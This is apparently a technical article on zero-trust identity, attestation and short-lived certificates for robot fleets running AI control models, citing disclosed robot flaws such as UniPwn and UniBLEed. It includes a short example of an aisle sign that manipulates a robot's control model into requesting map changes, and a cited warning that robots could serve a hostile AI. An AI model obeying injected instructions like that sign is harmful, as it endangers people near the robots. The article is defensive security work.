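# Zero-trust identity and code attestation for robots and AI models: signed artifacts, software bills of materials and short-lived certificates

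## Why robot fleets need zero trust, and the basic concepts

Zero trust is a computer security design in which no machine, program or user is trusted because of its place on the network. The system grants each access only after checking the requester's identity, the state of the requesting machine, and whether that machine needs the access for its work. Older designs put a firewall around an organisation's network and let the machines behind it communicate largely unchecked. An intruder who gets past the firewall, or plugs a laptop into a socket behind it, can then reach most of the network.

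Each robot in a fleet needs an identity that no other machine can use, and the fleet's operators need evidence of which software and AI model each robot is running. Attestation provides this evidence. A machine signs a report of the code it has loaded, and a different machine checks the report. Signatures on software and model files, inventories of their components, and certificates that expire after minutes to days support both identity and attestation. When a robot carrying a load among people receives a command, it should be able to verify the sender, who should in turn be able to verify the robot and the software that will carry out the command.

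### The parts of a fleet

In *Hacking Embodied AI*, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future advises buyers to treat a robot less as capital equipment and more as a networked device with cameras, microphones, radios, cloud dependencies and motors. A typical fleet has eight parts, and designers tend to take something for granted in each.

| Part | What it does | What designers usually assume |
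|---|---|---|
| Robot computer | Runs the robot's software and passes movements to the motors | Any program already on the computer may send commands |
| Motor controllers | Turn commands into motor currents and report positions | Every message on the robot's internal wiring comes from the robot computer |
| Control model | Turns sensor data and instructions into actions | The weights on disk are the ones the developer trained |
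| Fleet controller | Assigns tasks and sends commands | Whatever answers at the controller's address is the controller |
| Cloud service | Stores maps, logs and accounts, and relays remote access | A logged-in account may act on any robot it names |
| Update server | Delivers firmware, software and model weights | Whatever the server delivers comes from the maker |
| Operators | Start, stop and service the robots | Anyone who knows the shared password has permission |
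| Maker | Writes the firmware and offers remote support | The maker's staff, keys and build machines are sound |

An attacker who breaks into the fleet controller or the update server can reach every robot in the fleet, whereas breaking into one robot's computer gives access only to that robot. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) names credentials, cloud services and update channels as the likely targets. The research institute RAND says millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also judges that robots' benefits will outweigh their risks in most contexts, and that existing good practice could reduce those risks if operators apply it properly.

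In an example warehouse with 200 mobile robots, the fleet controller sends each robot 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, for a total of 10,000 commands a second. A robot driving at 2 metres a second travels 4 centimetres between commands. Each robot also runs a control model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, each copy of the model takes up 14 GB, and all 200 copies take up 2.8 TB. Security checks have to work at this command rate and with models of this size. If a robot must finish a 30-millisecond check on each command before it starts on the next, it falls further behind with every command.

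Many robots run ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, which is a set of open-source libraries and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. Developers split a robot's software into small programs called nodes. One node might read the camera while another plans a path. Nodes exchange data by publishing messages to named topics and subscribing to the topics they need. A planning node might publish speeds to a topic named /cmd_vel, and the node that drives the wheels acts on whatever arrives there.

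By default, ROS 2 carries these messages with the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. DDS needs no central server. Each program announces itself on the local network, discovers the others and exchanges messages with them directly. The standard has a security extension, but it is off by default in ROS 2. Without it, any machine that can reach the network and uses the same domain number (0, unless someone has changed it) needs no further permission to read the camera topic and publish speeds to the wheels.

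### How exposed robots are in practice

Mobile Industrial Robots, which makes robots that carry goods around factories and warehouses, shipped them with this weakness. According to a 2020 entry in the GCVE vulnerability database, the robots exposed their ROS system on every network interface, wired and wireless. Combined with another flaw, this let an attacker on the wireless network take control of the whole robot.

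INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, has described three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. INCIBE knew of no fix. Other robots have had different flaws. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes takeovers made possible by shared keys, and in another case, cloud permissions were so broad that one robot vacuum could command others.

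On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe weaknesses that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 require touching the hardware. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) allow an attack over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot records could have serious physical safety effects, but stressed that this was its own analysis and that nobody had demonstrated such attacks.

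These numbers cover only flaws that researchers have found and published. They do not measure the share of robots that are vulnerable, because the database does not count the robots that carry each flaw and has no records for products that nobody has examined. Popular and affordable robots probably attract more scrutiny than rare ones. The 79.1% figure also covers drones and AI software, so 65.5% is the better guide to robots. The maker may have quietly repaired a flaw listed as having "no confirmed fix", and a confirmed fix may not yet be installed on most machines. The compilers also have an interest in the subject. The group promotes robot hacking, as CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity* entry shows, and the security firm VicOne helped to build the database.

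Severity is even harder to measure. Flaws are usually identified by their entries in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a forum post about an earlier catalogue, quotes the list's statement that it contains no information on risk, impact or fixes. Users have to add these using their own judgement. The security consultancy IOActive (2026) argues that the standard severity score, CVSS, does not account for safety or the physical surroundings. CVSS treats a crash as loss of service whether the program was displaying a web page or holding up a load.

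The count does show that in about two thirds of the known robot flaws, an attacker needed only network access to the machine. The equipment around the robots can have the same problem. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) describes a flaw in CODESYS, a common software platform for the controllers that run conveyors and other machinery. The flaw affects 26 products, 13 of which have a fix.

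Attackers also need less skill than they once did, so obscurity now does little to protect a robot fleet. IOActive says that nine years earlier, people in the field thought attacking robots required specialist knowledge of ROS, embedded systems and machine dynamics, and it concludes that this barrier no longer exists. AI has also made flaws easier to find in general. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in a test by the AI company Anthropic, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when researchers simply pointed them at the code.

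### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A robot that doesn't trust files or senders based on their location needs another way to check that they are genuine. A few cryptographic tools provide this.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line setting or 14 GB of model weights. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two machines can therefore check whether their copies of the control model match by comparing 32 bytes. The hash alone doesn't identify who made the file, and an attacker who replaces a file on a server can usually replace the hash stored next to it.

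A digital signature links a file to the person or organisation that signed it. The signer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key sk secret and shares the public key pk. To sign a file m, the signer computes s = Sign(sk, H(m)), where H is the hash function. Anyone can then run Verify(pk, H(m), s), which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that file. This establishes only the file's origin and integrity. Faulty firmware still passes verification if it was properly signed, as does malware signed with a stolen private key.

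To verify a signature, a robot needs the right public key. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, such as "fleet controller, warehouse 3", for a stated period. A certificate authority, a service that all the parties have agreed to trust, signs the certificate. A robot then needs to store only the authority's public key to check certificates from machines it has never communicated with. This concentrates risk, because whoever controls the authority can create a valid identity for any machine in the fleet.

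Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects connections to websites. In ordinary use only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS both ends do, and a connection between a robot and its fleet controller proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The robot opens the connection, and the two ends exchange fresh random key material.
2. The controller sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign a record of the exchange so far.
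3. The robot checks that an accepted authority signed the certificate, that the certificate is within its period, that it carries the controller's name, and that the signature on the exchange matches the public key inside it.
4. The robot sends its own certificate and signature, and the controller makes the same checks.
5. Both ends use session keys, which they have computed from the exchange, to encrypt and authenticate every later message.

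The slow operations happen once, at the start. Protecting each later command takes microseconds, which is negligible against an interval of 20 milliseconds. The easiest mistake for builders to make is skipping the name check in step 3. Software that checks the authority's signature but ignores the name will accept any of the 200 robots as the fleet controller, because the same authority certified them all. A tester can find this fault by trying to connect as the controller with a robot's certificate, which should fail.

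### Zero trust as NIST defines it

Mutual TLS establishes who is at each end of a connection. Whether they should have the connection at all is a question of policy, and here the usual reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sets out seven tenets, in substance these:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect. In a fleet this includes the camera streams as well as the motors.
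2. All communication needs protection regardless of location, so traffic inside the warehouse gets the same treatment as traffic from the internet.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource for one session at a time, with only the privileges the task requires.
4. Policy responds to current conditions: the identity of the requester, the state of its machine, and possibly its behaviour and surroundings.
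5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its machines and considers none of them inherently trustworthy.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the organisation repeats them as conditions change.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its machines, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its security.

NIST presents the tenets as ideals that few organisations will fully meet. Two components put them into practice. The policy decision point decides whether to allow access, and the policy enforcement point allows or blocks it. For example, when the fleet controller requests access to drive robot 17, the request goes to an enforcement point, which may be a program on the robot or a gateway in front of it. The enforcement point forwards the request to the decision point, where a policy engine evaluates the controller's certificate,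 the latest evidence about its software, the written rules and any warnings from monitoring. A policy administrator then instructs the enforcement point to open or refuse the connection.

The third tenet makes this workable at the rate robots receive commands. If every command needed its own decision, the decision point would have to handle 10,000 requests a second, each within a fraction of 20 milliseconds. With one-hour sessions, it handles about 200 requests an hour, and each decision covers 180,000 commands. However, if someone takes over the fleet controller one minute into a session, the approval remains valid for another 59 minutes unless monitoring detects the takeover and the decision point orders the session closed.

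The position of the enforcement point matters as much as the rules it enforces. NIST calls the area behind it the implicit trust zone, because nothing there is checked again, and recommends making that zone as small as possible. If the enforcement point is at the robot's network connection, the zone contains the whole robot. Many robots link their motor controllers by a simple internal network such as CAN, whose messages carry no proof of their sender, so malicious code on the robot's computer can still move the motors. The decision point is also a target, because an attacker who controls it can approve any request, and one who knocks it offline can stop the fleet from working.

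A builder can measure how much a fleet still relies on network location for trust by connecting a laptop without credentials to the robots' network and recording every topic it can read, every page it can open and every command a robot accepts. Under zero trust, this list should be empty. The test should be run on a spare robot first because old devices can fail under unexpected traffic.

### Why office methods do not transfer to machines that move

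Zero trust developed in office networks, where wrongly refusing access usually delays someone by a few minutes. Robots are operational technology, meaning systems that sense or change the physical world. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. The guide calls the blanket use of office-style controls on such systems "neither reasonable nor feasible".

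One reason is availability. Operational systems often run continuously, and engineers install patches in agreed maintenance windows. CISA wants even changes to zero trust policy to go through formal engineering, safety and operational reviews. An office system that loses contact with its decision point can refuse everyone, but in the warehouse the same rule would halt 200 loaded robots in the aisles whenever a server restarted. The guide recommends that each network segment be able to sustain its critical functions with minimal outside help. For the robots, this suggests placing a decision point inside the building and letting approved sessions finish during an outage. The operator then accepts that an order to withdraw access may arrive late.

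Industrial equipment also stays in service for decades. Older components may have no security support from their makers, no way to hold an identity and no list of their software. CISA advises owners to protect such devices with network segmentation, monitoring and physical safeguards, and to require the missing features when they next buy equipment. Most robots are newer than the equipment around them, but those bought without these features today will have the same problems in the 2030s.

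According to the guide, most operational networks run without authentication or encryption. Even where a protocol such as Modbus has a secure version, operators often leave it off to stay compatible with old equipment. The fallback is a gateway that wraps the old traffic in TLS, which protects it between gateways but not between the last gateway and the device.

CISA's guide also departs from office practice by putting authentication and integrity, which signatures provide, ahead of secrecy, because encryption can add delay and complexity. The guide adds that an expired certificate will not halt operations if the messages remain readable. That is true only if the receiver is set to keep working and raise an alarm. A robot that rejects every message with an expired certificate will stop whether or not the messages were encrypted, so the builder has to choose the behaviour in advance.

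Safety places the strictest limit on zero trust in robots. The guide treats emergency access as non-negotiable and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the normal checks, expire soon and leave a detailed record. It also recommends separating safety systems from control systems, so that an intruder in one cannot disable the other. A person in front of a moving robot should not have to wait for a certificate check, so there is a good case for a physical stop button that works without the network. Stop commands sent over the network do need authentication, as do commands to start again. On the Vision 60, anyone on the Wi-Fi could send a stop command, and a stranger who can halt a fleet at will can extort the business that runs it.

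Some of the guide's advice suits fixed equipment better than robots. It favours physically separate networks and data that mostly flows outwards, while a mobile robot uses radio and has to receive commands all day. Robots therefore have to rely more on identity for the protection that walls and cables provide in a factory. CISA advises against linking the machines' identity system to the office's, because intruders such as Volt Typhoon steal office directory credentials and can use shared credentials to enter the control network. It tolerates shared privileged accounts among operators of existing equipment, with physical controls around them. Sharing a credential among robots does more damage because the decision point cannot tell robot 17 from robot 18, so it cannot single out a stolen robot and block it.

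## Giving every robot its own identity

Unitree, a Chinese maker of legged robots, built the same secret keys into every unit of several product lines. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the resulting flaw, known as UniPwn. IEEE RAS reported that it affected the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Owners connect these robots to Wi-Fi by sending them the network's details over Bluetooth. The robots accepted such messages from anyone who had the built-in keys, which Makris had published in July. A second fault, in how the robots processed the messages, then gave the sender root access, or complete control of the robot's software.

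Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found another key that several G1s shared, which protects configuration files. They put its effective strength at zero bits. Guessing a 128-bit key could take 2^128 attempts, but someone who buys one robot and extracts the key doesn't have to guess it for the others that share it. They also call the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, and their comparison with the industry credits it with "no hardcoded secrets". That seems to conflict with the shared key, which gives buyers reason to be wary of feature lists.

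Unitree's set-up procedure did not tie a key to one robot or check that the sender was the robot's owner. The published demonstration only restarted a robot, but the researchers warned that an infected robot could take over others within Bluetooth range. On 29 September 2025 Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, so owners of other models had reason to check theirs too.

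### From the factory to the scrapyard

The remedy is to give each robot its own key. The usual standard for such identities is IEEE 802.1AR, which defines a device identifier as "a cryptographic identity that is bound to a device", as quoted in *IDevID and IAK*, part of the manual for Keylime, an open-source tool that checks machines remotely.

The standard provides for two of these identities, each made up of a private key and a certificate. The maker installs the initial device identifier (IDevID), which should last for the life of the robot. The owner issues the local device identifier (LDevID) and can replace it. Over a robot's life the procedure runs as follows:

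1. In the factory, the robot's security hardware generates a private key and exports only the public half. If a factory computer generates the keys and copies them in, that computer and its backups may hold the identity of every robot the maker has sold.
2. The maker's certificate authority signs the IDevID certificate, which carries details such as the serial number. The maker records the serial number and public key, and sends the buyer a list of the robots in the order.
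3. When the robot arrives, it presents its IDevID to the owner's enrolment server and proves that it holds the private key. The server checks the maker's signature and looks for the serial number on the order. The robot then generates a second key, and the owner's authority certifies it as the LDevID of, say, robot 17.
4. The robot uses its LDevID to obtain the short-lived certificates with which its programs make their daily connections.
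5. At resale or scrapping, the owner revokes the LDevID, deletes the robot from the register, erases the owner's keys and data, and releases the robot from any account in the maker's cloud.

The most common mistake at step 3 is checking only the maker's signature. An attacker can buy a robot of the same model, and the signature on its factory identity will be just as valid. Keylime's default settings create a related problem because they let a machine register with only its security chip's key and no factory identity. An owner who wants to admit only robots that the maker has certified must change that default.

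An owner could skip the LDevID and use only the factory identity, but would then depend on the maker to withdraw it, and the robot would keep the same credential after a sale. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, the documentation for a commercial identity product that accepts only LDevIDs, describes the LDevID as something the owner can revoke or replace when ownership or policy changes. After a sale, the buyer starts again at step 3 with the same IDevID, and should first confirm that the seller's old account can no longer command the robot. When a robot is scrapped, the owner and the maker should both mark its serial number as retired, because circuit boards from scrapped machines get resold.

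### Where the private key can live

All of this depends on nobody being able to copy the private key. Builders have four common places to keep it.

| Place | Cost | Resistance to copying | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in flash storage | No extra hardware | Poor: anyone who can read the file can copy the identity | The identity moves with the storage, to the right robot or the wrong one |
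| Secure element, a small chip that holds keys and signs with them | One small part, and software to suit it | Good: the key stays in the chip | A new chip needs a new enrolment |
| TPM 2.0 (Trusted Platform Module), a standardised security chip | A larger part, though many PC-type boards already have one | Good: the key works only inside the chip | A new mainboard usually means a new TPM and a new enrolment |
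| Keys derived at boot under DICE | Little extra hardware, but the processor must support it | Good for the device secret, weaker for the keys that programs use | A new processor has a new secret and needs a new enrolment |

Keys stored in files leak easily. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes certificates on a Unitree G1 that any user of its computer could read. The investigators also recovered private keys from the robot that might have worked on Unitree's other services. Makers sometimes put credentials in even more exposed places. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists an Android control app containing fixed Wi-Fi and login credentials that anyone who took the app apart could read.

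A TPM stores keys and can also record which code the robot loaded at start-up. Its commands follow a standard, so existing enrolment software can use it directly. A secure element is often enough for a smaller component such as a motor controller, but the builder may have to write the connecting software.

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, suits components too small or cheap for a TPM. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes how it works. The processor contains a unique device secret (UDS). After each reset, fixed code computes a hash of the first piece of software that the maker can change, M, and puts the two through a one-way function f:

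CDI = f(UDS, H(M))

The processor then blocks access to the UDS until the next reset and passes the result, the compound device identifier (CDI), to M. Changing either the processor or the software changes the CDI.

*A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) examines a version in which this first layer of software derives two key pairs. The DeviceID key depends only on the CDI, while the alias key also depends on the hash of the application above this layer. The DeviceID key certifies the alias key, and only the alias key reaches the application. Updating the application therefore gives the robot a new alias key, which the same DeviceID key certifies. If the maker updates the first layer, however, the DeviceID changes and the enrolment server no longer recognises the robot. Makers should keep that layer small and have a way to re-enrol the whole fleet if the layer needs repair.

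The application holds the alias key in memory, so malicious code there could read the key and send it elsewhere. A TPM prevents this by signing inside the chip. DICE can otherwise serve the same purpose as a TPM; *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019) describes DICE identifiers as compatible with IEEE 802.1AR. Sisinni's doctoral thesis, *Zero-Trust Security of Network Nodes*, used DICE to build device identities and tested connections tied to both identity and software in industrial and 5G settings.

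None of these chips stops an intruder from using a key while it remains on the chip. Someone with root access to robot 17 can have its TPM sign messages for as long as the access lasts, but cannot copy the key and keep signing after the owner has removed the intruder. The hardware can also have flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found one, since patched, in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips.

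Software may also silently protect a key less well than the builder intended. EVE-OS, an operating system for computers outside data centres, creates its device identity in the TPM during boot but falls back on software if it finds no usable TPM, according to its *TPM Manager* documentation. This keeps machines running, but a fleet may then contain a few robots with copyable keys, so the register should record where each robot's key is stored.

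### Proving that a new key is inside the chip

An enrolment server cannot determine from a public key alone whether the matching private key is in a TPM or in a file on an attacker's laptop. Proving that it is in a TPM starts with the endorsement key (EK), which is unique to each TPM. The EK comes with a certificate that can be traced to the TPM's maker, as Linderud explains in an account of setting up such a server.

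The EK normally decrypts and does not sign, so the TPM needs an intermediate key called the attestation key (AK). The AK signs statements that the TPM itself has produced, and the TPM refuses to let other software use it to sign a forged one. In SPIRL's version the exchange goes like this:

1. The TPM creates a fresh AK and uses it to sign a statement that the device identity key is in the same chip.
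2. The server sends a random number, and the TPM signs it with the device identity key. The server checks the signature against the public key in the robot's LDevID certificate.
3. The server encrypts a random secret in such a way that only a TPM holding both this EK and this AK can recover it. The robot returns the secret.

The first exchange ties the device identity key to the AK, the second shows that the robot can use the device identity key now, and the third ties the AK to a genuine chip. Without the third, an attacker could create an "attestation key" in ordinary software and sign any statement with it. SPIRL's server abandons the attempt if the robot hasn't finished within five minutes.

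This version assumes that the robot already has an LDevID certificate. The owner's authority should require similar proof before it signs that certificate, or it may certify a key stored in a file. InfraCloud's *Device & Workload Authentication using TPM, SPIRE & Envoy* points to a provisioning tool based on the enrolment protocol of the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM.

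The server also needs a rule for which endorsement keys (EKs) to accept. It can accept any EK that a listed TPM maker has certified, or only the EKs on a list of the owner's own chips. A list for 200 robots takes up 6.4 kB, at 32 bytes per hash, and excludes every other TPM. An owner can also do without device certificates and identify robots by EK alone, as in SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key*. That saves work during installation, but the name then identifies the chip rather than the robot it is in, and the owner cannot change that name without replacing the TPM.

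Even the full proof covers only the chip, not the machine around it. If the TPM sits on a plug-in module, a thief can move the module to another computer. Repairs raise the same problem. When a technician replaces robot 17's mainboard, the owner should revoke the old LDevID before enrolling the new board under the same name. Otherwise the old board goes to the repair shop with a valid identity, and if the shop fixes it, two boards can authenticate as robot 17.

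### Naming each program with SPIFFE and SPIRE

A robot runs many programs, so an identity for the machine alone doesn't show which program is connecting. SPIFFE is a set of open specifications for naming software and giving it credentials, and SPIRE is the reference implementation. A SPIFFE name has the form spiffe://trust-domain/workload-identifier (Vega, 2020, *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*). The navigation program on robot 17 might be named spiffe://warehouse3.example/robot17/navigation. The trust domain, here the warehouse, is the set of machines and programs whose credentials come from the same authority.

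A SPIRE server issues the credentials, and each robot runs a SPIRE agent. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the sequence, which on a robot would be roughly this:

1. The agent starts and proves to the server which machine it is on. The server gives the agent an identity of its own.
2. The server sends the agent a list of the programs registered for that robot, with the conditions each must meet. The agent obtains their credentials and keeps them ready.
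3. A program opens a local connection to the agent and asks for its identity. The agent asks the operating system which process is at the other end, which user and group it runs as, and where its program file is.
4. The agent compares the answers with the registered conditions. If they match, it gives the program its credential.

SPIRE's documentation calls the check on the machine "node attestation" and the check on the process "workload attestation". Neither has to include signed evidence of the code the robot has loaded.

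SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists several methods for the machine check. The tpm_devid method uses a TPM with a device certificate, as above. Another, x509pop, accepts an existing certificate whose key may be in a file. A third uses a join token, a one-time password that the server generates. Join tokens are convenient for trying out the system, but they identify whoever holds the token rather than a particular robot.

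The process check needs no password. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that the agent's local interface is unauthenticated by design, so the agent and the programs must be on the same computer. The developer has no secret to hard-code, and so cannot repeat that part of UniPwn. But the agent relies on the operating system to identify each process, so someone with root access to robot 17 can start a process as any user and collect every identity registered for that robot. They cannot collect robot 18's identities, because the server never sent those entries to robot 17.

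If the builder's only conditions are a user name and a file path, a different program run under that name from that path receives the same identity. Vega's example, a payments service in a cloud, adds the ID of the container image (the package from which the program starts), which is harder to imitate. Even the image ID doesn't cover model weights that the process loads from outside the image.

The credential, a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), is either a certificate, which a program can use for mutual TLS, or a signed token. Vega recommends certificates wherever possible, because someone who intercepts a token can reuse it. An SVID lasts an hour by default. The agent generates the private keys on the robot and never sends them over the network.

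The server needs the most protection. According to Vega, an attacker who controls its database can register malicious programs or add keys to the set that every program uses to check others. Vega recommends a separate trust domain for each site, so that a break-in at one warehouse does not compromise identities at another. SPIFFE handles only authentication. It can establish that the caller is robot 17's navigation program, but the policy decision point has to decide whether that program may open the loading door.

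### Why the model, the navigation program and the operator need separate identities

Suppose all the programs on robot 17 share one certificate. Its control model receives camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and somebody puts up a sign in the aisle that leads the model to request a change to the warehouse map. The request is validly signed as robot 17's, and the map server has to accept it because the navigation program updates the same map with the same certificate. If each program had its own identity, the server could refuse the model's request and still accept updates from the navigation program.

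| Identity | What it needs | What to refuse | When to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control model's process | Camera images, current task, permission to propose actions | Changes to maps, speed limits or software | The owner recalls or replaces the model |
| Navigation process | Map, position, permission to send speeds to the wheels | Microphone recordings, task assignment | Its software turns out to have a serious flaw |
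| Operator | Start, stop and service functions for the robots on their shift | Robots at other sites, changes to the identity register | The shift or the job ends |

With separate identities, the owner can also shut down a faulty model while the navigation program drives the robot out of the way, and can tell from the logs which of the two sent a movement request.

Developers often load several ROS 2 nodes into one process to save time and memory. The SPIRE agent identifies processes, so it gives a model node and a navigation node in the same process the same credential, which can go unnoticed. To get separate credentials, the nodes need to run as separate processes, preferably as different users.

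Operators need a separate login because SPIRE identifies software, not people. It can identify the control desk's program, but three people may use that desk in a day. Each should log in personally, ideally with a hardware key, and the desk should send that person's identity along with its own. If it sends only its own, the log will show that the desk restarted robot 17 after an emergency stop, and nobody will be able to tell who checked the aisle first.

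### UniBLEed: a key for each robot, given to any customer

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two sets of flaws in the G1 EDU, a Unitree humanoid robot, under the name UniBLEed. One set let an attacker on the same network as the robot gain root access. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* attributes this to three weaknesses in firmware up to version 1.5.2. A bridge passed messages from the network into DDS, the robot's internal messaging system, without authenticating the sender. Any user of the robot's computer could read a file containing a static key. A fault in the handling of uploaded files provided the final step to root access.

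The other began over Bluetooth. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that a nearby device could obtain the robot's encrypted key without pairing. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it, and *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that Unitree appears to have relied on this as its security boundary. But the service decrypted the key for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. An attacker could then use the key to reach the robot's protected set-up functions and exploit a memory fault there to gain root access.

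Unlike the keys in UniPwn, this key belonged to one robot, but that gave little protection while the cloud handed each robot's key to any customer who asked. A TPM in the robot would not have checked whether that customer was allowed to control it. A service still has to decide which accounts may control which robot, and it needs an accurate record of owners, created at enrolment and updated when a robot is retired.

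In July 2026, before Laflamme published, Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything for this part of the fix. However, The Hacker News notes that anyone who already has leaked key material can still use it.

The faults in the robot itself needed new firmware, and on 28 August no version was confirmed to fix them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but he had not checked it himself. He had also shown, with two robots in one room, that one G1 could infect another. How quickly such an attack would spread through a warehouse is unknown.

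### Testing with a copied robot

A builder can test much of this by copying one robot's storage to another and trying to enrol the copy. The test needs two spare robots of the same model, A and B, with their motors disabled.

1. Enrol both robots normally and confirm that each appears under its own name. Otherwise a later refusal might only mean that the network is down.
2. Switch off A and copy its entire storage to B, including keys, certificates and settings.
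3. Start B and have it enrol as A. The server should refuse, record the reason and raise an alarm.
4. Have B connect to the fleet controller directly, using any unexpired certificates that came with the copy. The controller should refuse this as well.
5. Switch off B and restart A, which should work as before. Then erase the copy.

With a TPM, the disk that the builder copied may well contain some of A's key files. The private key in them is encrypted, and only A's chip can decrypt it. A copied certificate does not help B, because B cannot show that its own chip holds the matching key. Under DICE, B's processor derives keys from its own secret, so they do not match A's certificates.

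Step 4 catches a fault that step 3 can miss. If a robot keeps its device key in a TPM but its working keys on disk, the copy can pass as A until the certificate expires, or longer if the server lets it renew. If B does enrol as A in step 3, the builder should look first for a device key in an ordinary file, then for software that fell back to running without the TPM, and then for a server set to accept a certificate without proof of the chip.

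## Short-lived certificates: choosing a lifetime and renewing

A copied working key stays useful until its certificate expires or until every machine that might accept the certificate is set to refuse it. Cancelling a certificate before it expires is called revocation, and there are two established methods. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed list of cancelled certificates that machines download periodically. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a machine check a single certificate while making a connection.

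### Why revocation works badly for robots

Both methods depend on a network connection, and a robot between steel racks may not have one. If the robot accepts certificates whose current status it cannot check, a thief can keep using a stolen one by jamming the radio or blocking the status server. If it refuses them, any fault in the status server stops the fleet. An expiry date on the list limits how long a thief can exploit a missing connection, but the robot must then fetch a new list as often as it would fetch a new short-lived certificate.

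Revocation is unreliable even for websites, whose visitors are always online. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a vote among certificate authorities and browser makers on the rules for public certificates, cites overloaded status servers, slow or missing responses, and certificates that authorities failed to revoke on time. The Forum considers expiry dates "incredibly reliable" by comparison. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, makes the same argument on behalf of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free website certificates. With 90-day certificates, many visitors remain exposed to a stolen key for up to 90 days.

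ROS 2 gained certificate revocation late. Deng, Xu and colleagues examined its security extension in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022). Their project page, *Secure SROS2*, records that the ROS 2 developers adopted their suggestion of certificate revocation in July 2022. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security* says builders can now store a CRL alongside a node's keys, but somebody has to copy each new list to 200 robots. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* still describes a weakness that lets a compromised node keep its access after revocation. The signed files that set which topics a node may use have a similar problem. When an administrator issues a stricter file, the old one still has a valid signature, so a node can keep presenting it.

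When certificates have a short lifetime, each robot regularly asks the authority for a new one. To remove robot 17, the owner only has to tell the authority to refuse. The robot's last certificate then expires everywhere, including on machines that are offline. In SPIRE the command for this is "agent ban", which stops the robot from proving its identity to the server again. The similar "agent evict" only removes the current record, so a robot that still has a valid device certificate can rejoin immediately.

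The device certificates last for years and still need revocation. But only the enrolment server and the authority have to check them, and these few well-connected machines can easily keep an up-to-date list of revoked certificates.

A connection can stay open after its certificate expires, because TLS checks certificates when a connection starts and many programs never check them again. If the fleet controller allows sessions of up to one hour, a thief who connects just before the certificate expires can stay connected for another hour. The controller should close each connection when its certificate expires.

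### Working out the lifetime

Let L be the certificate's lifetime, and suppose each robot renews after a fraction f of it. A robot that was just about to renew when the authority failed has (1 − f)L left, so the fleet is sure to survive an outage of that length. A robot that renewed just before the owner began refusing has the full L left, so a stolen key works for at most L after that. A fleet of N robots makes N/(fL) renewals per unit of time. For the warehouse's 200 robots, with renewal halfway through (f = 0.5), this gives:

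| Lifetime | Outage the fleet survives | Longest use of a stolen key after refusal | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 400 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 16.7 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 0.56 |

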